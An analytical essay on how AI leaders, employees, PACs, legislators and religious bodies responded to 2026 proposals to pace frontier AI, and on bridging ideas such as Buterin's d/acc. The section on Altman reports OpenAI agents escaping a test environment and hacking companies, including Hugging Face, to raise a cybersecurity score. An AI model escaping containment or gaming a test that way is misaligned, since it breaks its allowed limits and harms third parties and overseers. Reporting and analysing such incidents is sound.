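In 2026 people with firm views about AI had several real compromises to accept or refuse, including a statement to sign, bills in Congress and an accord at the White House. Their responses can help show why they are firm. Someone who holds a sacred value should refuse even a small compromise on it, and get angrier if somebody adds money to the offer. Someone with a strong preference should bargain, and settle once the terms are good enough. Someone who is posturing should stay firm while it benefits them, then give way when their incentives change, even if nobody offers them anything.

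These responses can look alike. A believer and a hard bargainer will both turn down a poor first offer, and a bargainer and a poseur may both settle in the end. Accepting a compromise also reveals nothing if it doesn't affect what the person holds sacred. A successionist, for example, could easily sign a pledge on data privacy.

### A request for brakes

*Pacing the Frontier*, a signed statement published on 28 July 2026, asked the American government to support international work on technical and governance tools to "deliberately pace the frontier of automated AI development". Its main concern was AI that does AI research, which could speed up progress until nobody understands or controls the results. It argued that competition stops any company or country from slowing down alone, and that the world has no means of slowing down together. It did not ask any company to slow down now, or say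 when anyone should use the tools.

By the end of the first day, *Pacing the Frontier* had 1,134 signatures, including 533 from Anthropic, 330 from OpenAI, 191 from Google and 62 from Meta. Nearly a quarter of the signatories withheld their names, so some evidently thought that even this mild request could get them into trouble. The total passed 1,200 the next day (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*), reached 1,324 by 2 August (Willison, 2026, *Open letters about AI development*), and later rose to 1,386.

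Many of the signatories were senior, including Dario Amodei and several of Anthropic's other co-founders, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI who left to start Safe Superintelligence, signed within days. People on different sides of the argument over handover also signed, including Dean Ball, Jan Leike and roon. They could agree because people with different hopes for what AI will eventually do can all want the option of slowing down.

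Comments from 70 early signatories show how much disagreement the wording allowed. Micah Carroll of OpenAI thought the world might soon want a coordinated slowdown or even "an indefinite ban on AI development". Jeremy Hadfield of Anthropic did not think the current pace was dangerous yet. Danny Sawyer of Google feared that pacing could do more harm than good, but preferred a careful plan to one that governments improvise in a crisis. Grace Atwood of Anthropic wanted companies to put more effort into safety without slowing research. Peter Wildeford, head of policy at the AI Policy Network, had talked to many signatories and told Nolan that "they don't want a pause".

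A strict accelerationist should still have refused to sign, since creating ways to slow AI development makes it more likely that somebody will use them. The statement is therefore some evidence that hundreds of people who build frontier AI do not treat speed as sacred. It is not evidence about abolitionists, because only company employees could sign.

### Who stayed away

Amodei was the only chief executive of a major AI developer among the first 20 names on the list. Berkowitz (2026) writes in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that Elon Musk had "pointedly not joined" earlier industry calls for a slowdown. Musk has warned about AI for years, so he probably had some reason other than thinking AI was safe.

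Microsoft had already organised a different letter, *Open Weights and American AI Leadership*, dated 24 July, which 235 companies signed, including Nvidia, Amazon and Y Combinator. It defended open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, against possible government restrictions. Such models are hard to reconcile with pacing because nobody can recall them after release. Willison notes that OpenAI signed late and that Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic replied that it had never advocated a ban on open-weight models but wanted a crackdown on rivals who train their models on the output of other companies' models.

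These choices partly follow the companies' business interests. Nvidia sells chips to almost everyone who runs a model, while Anthropic sells access to models whose weights it keeps private. OpenAI contributed to both documents, which suggests it is keeping its options open.

David Sacks, a technology investor who advises President Trump on AI, argued against a slowdown because China would catch up. He also suspected the companies of "regulatory capture", meaning that they wanted rules that would hurt smaller competitors. Someone who objects for these reasons could accept a slowdown that also bound China and did not favour big companies.

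### Sam Altman after the Hugging Face break-in

Sam Altman's change of tone is more informative than Amodei's signature, because Altman had been a leading advocate of acceleration. On 21 July OpenAI revealed that its AI agents had escaped from a closed test environment and hacked into at least two companies, including Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. The agents were trying to get a higher score on a cybersecurity test.

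Altman said this was the first security breach he had felt "viscerally", according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. He said it had forced OpenAI to pause its own model training. He then said on a podcast that developers might have to pace AI to give society time to "harden". On 29 July he told reporters that he had talked to White House officials about the need for pacing, and that OpenAI had helped shape the wording of the employees' statement.

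So speed is probably not sacred to Altman. It is harder to tell whether he changed his mind or only his public position. The break-in gave him new evidence that AI could get out of control, which should change the mind of anyone whose support for speed rests on a forecast. But it also made recklessness politically riskier, since senators began to investigate and the public was alarmed, so someone who had only pretended to believe in speed would have changed his tone at the same moment. Yudkowsky's reversal at the Singularity Institute is easier to interpret, because nobody was threatening him when he abandoned the project.

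### From a slowdown to an accord

On 12 September Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier*, an essay in his own name. He wrote that he had become convinced over "the last few months" that investing in safety was no longer enough, and that companies must slow how fast they improve their models. Within nine hours Musk, Altman and Demis Hassabis had endorsed the idea. *AI leaders join call for a slowdown in new developments* (Gibson, 2026) reproduces the essay's opening, in which Amodei also explains that progress feels urgent to him because his father died of a disease that became curable a few years later. Deaths like this are the accelerationists' best argument, and Amodei treats that argument as one consideration among several, as a person facing a tragic trade-off would.

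He also thought democracies could slow down only by as much as American companies lead Chinese ones, because any further delay would let China pull ahead. This is a bargainer's position, since he specified how much he would give up and what would change that amount.

Amodei's one promise that did not depend on his rivals was to give outside evaluators the same access as Anthropic's employees so that they could check safety procedures and report incidents. Altman said OpenAI would do this too. Critics were unimpressed. *Anthropic, OpenAI CEOs call for slowdown in AI development* (Berkowitz, 2026) quotes the investor Chamath Palihapitiya, who thought Amodei was arguing for concentrating power "with Anthropic". Sacks dared Anthropic and OpenAI to slow down without waiting for the government.

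Seventeen days later Amodei, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg, Google's Sundar Pichai, Nvidia's Jensen Huang and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. President Trump called it "morally binding". The one-page accord recommends internal controls on models, a dedicated team to run those controls, an outside auditor and an independent committee of the board. *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) sums up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves." *Prominent tech CEOs sign voluntary White House AI safety accord* (Deutscher, 2026) points out that the companies had already adopted several of the recommended practices.

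The accord contained almost nothing an accelerationist would refuse, so Huang's signature reveals little. Amodei's reveals slightly more, because he had just asked for a slowdown and he accepted a document without one, calling it only "a start". Someone who held pacing sacred might have refused to sign such a weak substitute.

### Why a selfish company might do the same

A company can call for pacing, keep racing and later slow down without caring about anyone outside it. Suppose two companies will each be worth $1 trillion if they develop AI at the same speed. If only one races, it will be worth $1.4 trillion and the other $0.4 trillion. A disaster would make both worthless. The table shows each company's expected value under invented risks of disaster.

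| | Both pace | One races | Both race |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chance of disaster if racing is fairly dangerous | 10% | 20% | 30% |
| Expected value | $0.90 trillion each | $1.12 trillion for the racer, $0.32 trillion for the other | $0.70 trillion each |
| Chance of disaster if racing is very dangerous | 10% | 50% | 60% |
| Expected value | $0.90 trillion each | $0.70 trillion for the racer, $0.20 trillion for the other | $0.40 trillion each |

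If racing is fairly dangerous, each company does better by racing, whatever its rival does, although both would prefer that both pace. Their executives would sincerely sign a request for a binding slowdown and keep racing until they got one. If racing is very dangerous, neither company gains by racing against a rival that paces, but neither wants to pace alone. A public promise could then be enough to move both from racing to pacing.

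*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) reaches a similar result with a fuller model of companies that care only about profit. Both racing and pacing can last when the danger is moderate, but only pacing can last when it is high enough. So even a real slowdown would not prove that a company's leaders had put humanity ahead of money.

The companies' reluctance to slow down unless their rivals do is equally poor evidence that they hold speed sacred. In a model in *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), three competing companies get through the most dangerous period of AI progress in 18 months, but would take 69 months under a common rule. Part of the difference comes from impatience and indifference to the harm they might do to one another, and the rest comes from competition for a commercial prize.

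Companies have also committed enormous sums on the assumption that progress will stay fast. *Who Can Say No?* (2026) cites an estimate that Anthropic agreed to buy up to $517 billion of computing power in the eleven months to August 2026. Martin notes in *Why AI’s Biggest Rivals Are Suddenly Calling for Restraint* that AI stocks fell after the September calls for restraint. An executive who privately wanted to stop would have to persuade investors and creditors as well as rivals.

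Concern for reputation, by contrast, favoured putting safety first in public. The September statements came less than two months before the midterm elections, while members of Congress were demanding action on AI and Senator Bernie Sanders was campaigning for a forced pause. Berkowitz suggests that putting safety first in public may have been the industry's only way to avoid a crackdown on terms set by others. Musk also had an interest in good relations with Amodei, because Anthropic is a major customer for his data centres.

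### Spending against AI regulation

The accelerationists' main political organization is Leading the Future, a network of super PACs, which can spend unlimited money on American elections. Its backers include Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman. They want to block state AI rules and punish lawmakers who promote them, according to *What AI companies want for their midterm millions* (Stan, 2026). A rival network, Public First, supports regulation and has received $20 million from Anthropic.

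Bot Mutiny's *Leading the Future AI Super PAC* (2026) cites The Intercept's analysis of campaign records, which shows that the two networks spent $50.7 million in the primaries. They spent $21.3 million of that on one candidate, Alex Bores, who had written an AI safety bill in the New York legislature. Bores lost in June and said afterwards that the spending "really served to elevate the issue of AI".

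Bores's bill was already law, so defeating him could not undo it. Wanting to punish someone for proposing limits is one sign of a sacred value, but here it also made tactical sense, because other legislators who saw what happened to him might decide to work on something else.

Leading the Future's behaviour that autumn fits the tactical explanation better. *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms* (Sledge, 2026) reports that AI super PACs changed their tactics after a backlash from voters in both parties. By 26 October, Leading the Future had spent only $7.4 million on the general election and had $34 million in cash. Only 5% of AI super PACs' direct spending had gone to contested general-election races. Leading the Future had also passed more than $30 million through newly created Delaware companies, which a watchdog said broke disclosure rules. People defending something sacred might have spent the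 remaining money on hopeless races as a matter of honour, but Leading the Future saved it, perhaps to use on the next Congress.

The results were bad for the industry anyway. Democrats won control of Congress, and anger about data centres contributed to some of their victories (Chow, 2026, *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms*). Most of the Republicans whom AI super PACs supported lost, including the South Carolina candidate they spent the most on in the general election. Public First called this "a crushing blow" to the campaign against regulation (Stan, 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). The AI and cryptocurrency industries together spent $250 million, and most of the money in competitive races went to losing candidates, according to *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026).

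These losses made regulation harder to oppose. If Leading the Future's donors now accept rules they used to fight, they were bargaining or posturing. If they spend more in 2028 on a cause that has become even less popular, the case that they treat it as a sacred value will be stronger, though they might just think regulation would cost them more than election spending does.

### Trading away state laws

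Accelerationists and many AI companies want Congress to override state AI laws (pre-emption). In 2025, Republicans in Congress proposed a ten-year ban on enforcing state AI laws and offered little in return. The Senate rejected it 99 to 1.

In June 2026 the Republican Jay Obernolte and the Democrat Lori Trahan proposed a draft compromise bill in the House (Kelley, *Lawmakers propose AI framework that would preempt state laws for 3 years*, 2026). It would suspend state laws on AI development for three years and require audits of OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and Google DeepMind twice a year. House Democrats rejected it within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and trade unions and consumer groups also objected. Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reports that a safety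 group thought the draft did too little about the dangers of advanced AI.

These critics objected to the terms when they called the offer "too little", and most of them could presumably have accepted a stronger federal law in exchange for the state ones. Their quick refusal was therefore not necessarily a refusal on principle.

A few days later, the White House offered a different trade. It would support laws on children's online safety, unauthorised digital replicas of people and age checks if Congress overrode state AI laws (Stan, 2026, *White House offers to trade state AI preemption*). This was shrewd if Tetlock is right about trade-offs. Giving up a state's protections for an industry's profits looks like a taboo trade-off, but giving them up to protect children can look like a tragic one. Free-speech groups still objected, because the new laws threatened something they cared about.

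By September, Senate negotiators were offering much more. Their draft would still override state laws, but would give AI companies a legal duty of care and let the federal government block unsafe models, according to *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, 2026). Anthropic's head of public policy had just called for a national law that included a similar blocking power.

The terms therefore improved from almost nothing to audits and then to a veto over new models. This resembles ordinary bargaining, but different legislators wrote each proposal, and they did so to win votes, not on behalf of Marc Andreessen or Guillaume Verdon. The September draft would be a good test of both men, because anyone who thinks that every delay to AI is a form of murder should oppose a government veto over models, even in exchange for removing fifty sets of state rules.

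### The Rome Call

Religious bodies and technology companies have agreed fairly easily. In February 2020 the Vatican's Pontifical Academy for Life, Microsoft, IBM, the Italian government and the UN's Food and Agriculture Organization signed the Rome Call for AI Ethics. Its six principles are transparency, inclusion, responsibility, impartiality, reliability, and security and privacy. Jewish and Muslim leaders signed in January 2023. Cisco and the Archbishop of Canterbury followed in April 2024, and representatives of several Asian religions joined in Hiroshima that July.

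The companies conceded very little. Microsoft had published six principles in 2018 that were nearly the same as the Rome Call's: fairness, reliability and safety, privacy and security, inclusiveness, transparency, and accountability. The Rome Call also has no inspectors or penalties. It names facial recognition as a technology that could threaten human rights. IBM stopped selling general-purpose facial recognition four months later, but it cited racial justice and policing when it explained the decision.

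The Vatican's main concession was to base its argument for human dignity in the Rome Call on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, so an atheist can sign the document. The Vatican did not have to weaken any of its categorical red lines, because the Rome Call does not deal with AI priests, autonomous weapons or machines that claim to be persons. In experiments by Ginges and colleagues, absolutists softened when the other side gave up something it held sacred. The Rome Call's signatories made no such sacrifice, and reached agreement by leaving out the subjects that might have required one.

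In February 2026, the Pentagon demanded that Anthropic let the armed forces use its models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic refused to drop two restrictions, on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. The government then told its agencies to stop using Anthropic's products and labelled the company a risk to the military's supply chain. This is one of the few cases in which an AI company has kept to a red line despite serious and immediate consequences. But Amodei's position on weapons was conditional, since he objected that today's AI is too unreliable to be trusted with them. The Catholic objection to a machine that chooses whom to kill would apply however reliable the machine became.

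### How much an act has to cost

Suppose that 20% of AI executives are believers who hold speed sacred. If 30% of believers would sign a harmless statement about pacing to protect their reputation, and 60% of other executives would sign it, then 11% of the signatories would be believers, so signing hardly separates the two groups. Now suppose that the companies must agree to a binding six-month halt, which only 2% of believers and 40% of the others would accept. Just over 1% of those who accept would be believers.

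*Pacing the Frontier*, the White House accord, the Rome Call and the October 2025 statement on superintelligence are all much closer to the harmless statement. The employees who signed *Pacing the Frontier* took some risk by criticising a race in which their employers compete, but the risk was small once their own leaders had joined in. Jacob Coxon, a researcher at Anthropic, signed in July and gave up more in September, when he resigned and accused the leading AI companies of gambling with people's lives. His resignation is good evidence that he meant it, but it does not show that he would reject every compromise, because he may have left over the pace or secrecy of the work rather than its goal.

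OpenAI's pause in training after the break-in was also a real sacrifice, though it may have been short, and the company needed to find out what had gone wrong anyway. Altman's decision not to take OpenAI public in 2026 was a smaller sacrifice than it looks. He said he wanted to be able to make "confident safety decisions", but Basu notes that OpenAI was reportedly seeking at least $30 billion from private investors at the same time. Giving outsiders the access of an employee could be damaging if they publish embarrassing findings, so the promise will mean more once they have published some.

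Sacks's dare remains the simplest test of the company leaders. Amodei's reasoning implies that American companies could slow down by up to the length of their lead without letting China overtake them. A company that delayed its next training run by three months, and let its evaluators confirm the delay, would lose customers and perhaps its place in the race, but it would show that its leaders wanted a slower pace enough to accept those losses.

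## Defensive accelerationism and other proposals for common ground

Several writers have looked for an arrangement that people with opposed hopes for AI could all accept, and that would last longer than a three-month delay to a company's next model. The best-known proposal is defensive accelerationism (d/acc), from Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum. He wants people to develop protective technologies faster and to take much more care over those that help attackers.

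### Defence, attack and freedom

In *My techno-optimism*, Buterin (2023) replied to Andreessen's manifesto a month after it appeared. He agreed that technology has done enormous good and that delaying it does great harm. But he thought that only some ways of developing it would turn out well, and that the pursuit of profit would not automatically lead people to choose them.

The "d" in d/acc can stand for defence, decentralisation, democracy or differential, and Buterin thinks these belong together. People who are easy to attack need a strong protector, who may then stay in power permanently, while people who can easily defend themselves can also govern themselves, as the Swiss did behind their mountains. Similarly, if buildings filter their air well enough that viruses rarely spread, a government has less reason to order lockdowns during a pandemic.

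He sorts defensive technology into four areas:

- Large-scale physical defence includes infrastructure that keeps working when supply chains fail, such as the satellite internet that kept Ukraine online.
- Biological defence includes air filters, cheap tests, early detection of epidemics and vaccines that local laboratories can make.
- Cyber-defence deals with attackers whom everyone recognises as attackers, such as a thief who empties a digital wallet.
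- Information defence deals with cases where people disagree about who the attacker is, as they often do over misinformation. Buterin's favourite example is Community Notes, which adds a correction to a tweet when users from across the political spectrum approve of it.

None of this would obviously stop a superintelligence, and Buterin distrusts two common answers. One is to let a single trusted body build superintelligence. He ran nine small polls on social media, asking whether people would rather have one company, government or international body monopolise advanced AI, or have everyone wait ten years. Waiting won all nine, seven of them by at least two to one. The respondents were probably warier of central power than most people, though, because they follow a cryptocurrency founder.

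The other answer is to have many rival AIs keep one another in check. Buterin told the podcast of 80,000 Hours, a careers charity, that this works if every AI grows exponentially, since the ratios between them stay the same. If growth is faster than exponential, the leader pulls away. Suppose an AI of capability *x* improves at the rate *x*², and that one AI starts at 1.1 and its rival at 1. After a time *t*, each has reached

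1 / (1/*x*₀ − *t*)

where *x*₀ is its starting point. At *t* = 0.9 the leader is at 110 and its rival at 10, so a 10% lead has become an elevenfold one.

Buterin hopes that people will instead merge with AI gradually, first through tools that respond closely to their users, and later through brain–computer interfaces and perhaps uploaded minds. This is a transhumanist vision, so d/acc is not entirely neutral ground. A Catholic or an abolitionist could support his air filters but still reject the future he hopes they will lead to.

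### Liability and an emergency brake

AI safety researchers objected that good defences might take half a century to build, while superintelligence might arrive in about six years. In *d/acc*, Buterin (2025) called this the most compelling criticism he had received and considered two ways to slow dangerous AI.

His first choice is to let people sue when AI harms them. He would start with users, because they decide what an AI does and holding them liable would push companies to sell tools that do only what the user intends. Since many users couldn't pay the damages from a catastrophe, he would also consider letting people sue the companies that run or develop the models. He also suggests liability for the owners of any equipment that an AI hijacks to cause a disaster. A hospital might then have to pay because an AI took over its servers, which would give every hospital a strong reason to secure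 its computers. Lawsuits are least useful against extinction, because nobody could collect damages afterward.

Buterin would want the means to cut the world's computing power by 90 to 99% for one or two years if he became convinced that liability was not enough. Every industrial AI chip would contain a secure component that shuts the chip down unless it receives three signatures each week from major international bodies, at least one of them with no military ties. The same signatures would unlock every chip, so nobody could exempt a favoured company or army. Consumer laptops would not need the signatures.

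Better training methods would offset a cut in computing power fairly quickly. At the threefold yearly improvement that Scher and colleagues cite, they would make up for a 90% cut in about 2.1 years and a 99% cut in about 4.2. Methods would probably improve more slowly during the cut, because researchers need computers to test their ideas. So a pause of a year or two looks feasible, and Buterin accepts that it would be a stopgap.

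A bigger problem is that any one of the signing bodies could shut down nearly all industrial AI by refusing to sign. Creating that power seems inconsistent with opposing centralisation. Governments would also have to require the component years in advance, since chips without it would keep working.

Still, people can agree to develop the ability to restrain AI while disagreeing about when to use it, as the signatories of *Pacing the Frontier* did. In *On restraining AI development for the sake of safety* (2026), Joe Carlsmith, a philosopher who works at Anthropic but was speaking for himself, lists this ability as one of three things developers need for safety. The others are progress in making AI safe and the ability to judge how dangerous it is.

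### What supporters have funded and built

Much of the money has gone into biology. In 2021 a windfall of Shiba Inu coins, a joke cryptocurrency, paid for two organisations, CryptoRelief and Balvi. CryptoRelief first worked on the Covid emergency and later supported medical research in India. Balvi has funded vaccine projects, cheap molecular tests and EPIWATCH, which searches public data for early signs of an epidemic. Balvi requires everything it funds to be open source.

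Other projects protect privacy. In 2023 hundreds of people at Zuzalu, a gathering in Montenegro, used an app called Zupass to prove they were residents without revealing their identities. The investor Entrepreneur First has run a start-up programme called def/acc.

These projects would be worth having even if AI stopped improving, which makes them easy to support. For the same reason, their success is weak evidence of whether defenders can keep up with advanced AI.

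### Would defence hold?

Many tools help both attackers and defenders. Software that finds security flaws helps a bank repair them and a thief exploit them, and research on how viruses spread can lead to better filters or to a worse virus. Buterin admits that the line between offense and defense is blurred, but points out that people value freedom without agreeing on every case of it. When each side gets a tool may matter more than what the tool does. If banks get the flaw-finding software three months before thieves do, they can make most of the repairs in time. But keeping the software secret for those three months is hard to reconcile with a commitment to open source.

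Persuasion may naturally favour attackers. An AI can learn to manipulate people by trying messages and seeing which work. It is much harder to train an AI to help people reason well, because there is no equally clear sign of success.

The physicist Michael Nielsen is more hopeful about protecting the world around AI. *On Existential Risk, and Michael Nielsen's Future* (nescio13, 2026) quotes his comparison with fire codes. Societies don't make matches safe, Nielsen says, but "align the entire external world through materials and surveillance and institutions". This is a good model for accidents and ordinary crime. Unlike a fire, however, a capable adversary can study the safeguards and look for a way around them. Nielsen's approach also relies on surveillance, which d/acc was supposed to make less necessary.

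Superintelligence is the hardest case. *AI 2027*, a scenario by Daniel Kokotajlo and others, includes a version in which AI kills everyone, partly with engineered diseases. Buterin (2025) pointed out in *My response to AI 2027* that in the same version people can cure cancer and even ageing by 2029. He argued that people with medicine that good would be difficult to wipe out with a virus, especially if they had powerful AIs of their own. In a LessWrong discussion, *Vitalik's response to AI 2027*, the researcher Abram Demski answered that a superintelligence would probably find a better way to kill people than any we can think of.

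Buterin's argument is strong against a single rogue AI in a world of trustworthy ones, but much weaker if developers train all the leading systems in similar ways, because the defenders' AIs might then share the attacker's aims. Demski's reply is hard to refute, but it would count equally against any defence, however good. AI also leaves less room for error than Buterin's historical examples. Countries agreed to protect the ozone layer after scientists had seen the damage, but nobody would survive an extinction to learn from it.

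### Who should hold the lead

Buterin has since extended his distrust of central power to companies that care about safety. Alexander (2026), in *Against SURA*, prefers a global pause, ideally lasting decades. If that proves impossible, he wants safety-minded companies to follow what he calls Plan C, in which they stay ahead, stop together just before reaching superintelligence and use their lead to work on alignment.

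Buterin (2026), in *Contra Scott on SURA*, objects that Plan C is equivalent to a nationalist plan to win the race, since both rest on the belief that "we are the good guys". If everyone who felt sure of their good intentions acted this way, everyone would race. The comparison is a little unfair to Alexander, who wants Plan C only as a fallback. But a rival can't easily tell a reluctant racer from an eager one, and may speed up in response to either.

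Buterin's alternative combines publicly available models with distributed defences, cryptographic checks and international oversight, according to EconoTimes' *Vitalik Buterin Calls for AI Safeguards Beyond One Company* (2026). EconoTimes' *Buterin Says Closed AI Race Could Put Global Power in Few Hands* (2026) reports that he also favours splitting up model weights, presumably so that no holder could run a model alone.

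Open models would give defenders everywhere good tools, but nobody can withdraw one that turns out to be dangerous. danielms (2026) replies in *Open Weight Models are not the immediate problem* that today's open models are too weak to start improving themselves, and that governments should stop frontier development instead. danielms works for a company that serves open models. The argument will need rechecking with each new release.

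### Choosing the order, or stopping at tools

D/acc is a version of an older idea called differential technological development. In 2002 Nick Bostrom argued that people probably can't block a lucrative technology forever, but may be able to change the order in which technologies arrive. Suppose software for designing deadly viruses would arrive in 2030, but factories that can produce a vaccine within days would not arrive until 2032. Delaying the software by a year and speeding up the factories by a year would close the gap, with both arriving in 2031.

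This principle doesn't settle whether to speed up the development of superintelligence. Bostrom hoped at the time that superintelligence would protect people from other dangers, while Buterin sees independent superintelligence as one of the main dangers. And someone who thinks society already relies too heavily on technology won't care much about developing technologies in a better order.

Anthony Aguirre of the Future of Life Institute wants AI development to stop at powerful tools. In *Keep the Future Human* (2025), he describes AGI as a combination of high autonomy, generality and intelligence, and argues that systems without all three are much easier to control. For example, a program that designs proteins very well but does nothing else could not take over a government. He would cap training at 10²⁷ FLOP, a thousand times the level at which MIRI's proposed ban begins, and impose strict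 liability on developers of systems that combine all three qualities.

Aguirre's plan could deliver many of the cures that accelerationists want. It would be hard to maintain, however, because customers like AI systems to have autonomy, generality and intelligence. An assistant that asks permission at every step is slower than one that doesn't. A clever programmer can also join several narrow tools into something that behaves like a general agent.

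### A humanism that allows people to change

The philosopher Shannon Vallor rejects the idea that machines should replace people, without claiming that human nature is fixed. In *The AI Mirror* (2024), she argues that today's AI reflects patterns from humanity's past, while people always have to decide what to make of themselves next. Sigal Samuel, who reported on the Worthy Successor symposium, also wants a humanism that leaves room for people to change.

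Many transhumanists could accept this if it let them decide how to change themselves. It gives less guidance on when change becomes replacement. If everyone's grandchildren gradually uploaded their minds, Vallor's readers could reasonably disagree about whether humanity had matured or gone extinct. They would at least agree that nobody should make that choice for everyone else.

### Moral trade

People with different visions can still make deals. The philosopher Toby Ord uses the term "moral trade" for exchanges that become possible because the two sides have different moral views. For example, a meat-eater who cares about global poverty might give up meat if a vegetarian starts donating to poverty charities, and both would think the trade made the world better.

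The rival super PACs could do something similar. Leading the Future and Public First spent heavily on opposite sides of Alex Bores's primary. If each had spent $1 million less, much of the effect would have cancelled out, and they could have given the $2 million to vaccine research. But each would have to trust that the other would keep its promise and had really planned to spend the money. Otherwise, a group that never intended to spend anything could demand payment for holding back.

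Larger trades could cover the future. Suppose that successionists place 99% of the future's value outside Earth, while their opponents place 90% of it on Earth. If each side has an even chance of getting everything, each can expect half of what it wants. If successionists take space and their opponents keep Earth, they get 99% and 90% of what they want, respectively. Both sides would also be giving up something they care about deeply, which may help, because this kind of concession softened the absolutists whom Ginges and colleagues studied.

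### Three possible settlements

Suppose that governments could enforce any of three agreements. The first would ban superintelligence for 20 years but allow work on weaker AI. The second would keep people in control of Earth and leave digital minds free everywhere else. The third would permanently ban superintelligence but allow advanced tools. Nobody has offered these exact terms, so the answers below are inferences from what each group has argued.

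| Family | A 20-year delay | People keep Earth, digital minds are free elsewhere | Advanced tools, no superintelligence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Transhumanists | Yes for the young, who can wait. No for many old people, who might die first. | Yes, because they could enhance themselves here or leave as uploads. | Yes for those who mainly want longer lives. No for those who hope to become superintelligent. |
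| Accelerationists | No, because they blame the delay for every death that faster progress would have prevented. | Yes for Verdon, who wants intelligence to spread. Probably no for Andreessen, who wants machines to work for people. | No, because it would limit progress for ever. |
| Successionists | Yes for the patient, because 20 years is nothing beside billions. | Yes for most, because they would get nearly everything. No for those who oppose any human control of digital minds. | No, because no worthy successor could ever exist. |
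| Religious objectors | Yes, because waiting breaks no red line. | No for Catholics, because it would treat tools as persons. | Yes, if people still make the decisions about life, freedom and force. |
| Opponents of AGI | Yes as a start, because it stops development now. Many would fight to renew it. | No, because a free superintelligence could come back for Earth. | Yes for most, because nobody would build what they fear. No for Stop AI, which would ban many of the tools too. |

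Handoverists hold views similar to the successionists' but would answer differently. They could accept the delay if researchers spent it on alignment. Those keen on AI rule would dislike the second settlement, which leaves people in charge of Earth, and would reject the third because it would never give them an AI fit to take charge. Those merely resigned to AI rule would probably be relieved by the second.

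Delaying AI has the widest support, but people disagree about whether the delay would end. wolajacy (2026), in *Despite the risks, this is the best chance to jump*, argues that a pause would frighten investors, that the current momentum would be very hard to restore, and that never building superintelligence is worse than a moderate risk of extinction. Grace (2026), in *Live disagreements with people around me*, thinks people are unlikely to put off AI for an extremely long time because they would hardly forget something so valuable. Her argument seems stronger over a century than over a decade. Investors might well stay away for some years after a ban, which would matter a lot to a 75-year-old.

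A fixed end date is also a problem for people who expect current methods to lead to extinction, as Bensinger, tanagrabeast and colleagues do in *The Problem* (2025). If those methods had hardly improved after 20 years, the danger would return when the treaty expired. Grace and wolajacy might both accept a ban that continued only if each new generation voted for it, but accelerationists would see it as a ban that might never end.

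The second settlement needs better defences than anything Buterin has proposed. The digital minds could have more than two billion times as much solar energy as the people they had promised to leave alone, and people could not get Earth back if the minds broke that promise.

The third already has some support in Congress. Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar have introduced the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, which would also pause advanced AI development. danielms supports stopping frontier AI development this way while leaving other AI alone.

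### Which demands can coexist

The easiest demands to satisfy concern only the lives of the people who make them, because a law that protects everyone's choice gives each person what they want. One neighbour can take drugs to live to 200 while another refuses them, and a church can turn away robot priests while the temple next door welcomes them.

No such law can satisfy both an abolitionist who wants superintelligence to exist nowhere and a successionist who wants it to fill the universe. Dividing the territory doesn't help, because each side cares about what happens in the other's share. The abolitionist would object even to a single superintelligence on a moon of Jupiter, and the successionist would regard every empty galaxy as a waste.

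Whether such a demand leaves room for compromise can depend on the reason behind it. Someone who opposes all superintelligence because it might kill her children could in principle accept a distant one if she trusted the defences, but someone who thinks it is wrong to build such a mind anywhere could not. Likewise, a successionist who wants most of the universe can give up Earth, but one who objects to any limit on digital minds cannot make any such concession.

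Demands about one's own life can also conflict. If enhanced people can do a week's work in an hour, their neighbours may be free to stay unenhanced but unable to earn a living. Those neighbours would need a guaranteed income or a share of the land as well as the legal right to refuse enhancement. They might also need political protection, since enhanced people could become much better at winning elections.

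### Have bridging visions won anyone over?

People from both camps have taken d/acc seriously, though this doesn't show that any of them changed sides. Before publishing his first essay on the idea, Buterin got comments from Nate Soares of MIRI and from Sriram Krishnan, then a partner at Andreessen Horowitz. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter described the essay as more nuanced than the accelerationist writings it answered. In *Notes on Vitalik Buterin's techno-optimism*, Nielsen (2023) thought the essay brought together many ideas often seen as opposed.

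Meetings provide slightly better evidence. In November 2024 the Ethereum conference Devcon held a day of talks on d/acc, and its *d/acc closing panel* (2024) included Buterin and the economists Robin Hanson and Eli Dourado. Buterin was pleased that people from very different fields took a real interest in one another's work. But he was judging his own event, and most of the audience had come for a conference about Ethereum, which he co-founded.

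Buterin complains that some people call themselves supporters of defensive accelerationism (d/acc) but say their focus is "OFFENSE". No published survey seems to have tracked whether d/acc or any of the alternatives changed what accelerationists or abolitionists would accept.

Buterin has counted Scott Alexander among his five greatest heroes since his teens, and says Alexander's essays on tolerance became central to his own philosophy. But they still disagree about whether a careful company should try to win the AI race.

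The clearest change of position on record is Buterin's own. In 2023 he offered little more than vague appeals not to build risky kinds of superintelligence. By January 2025, after criticism from AI safety researchers, he was describing how to switch off up to 99% of the world's computing power.
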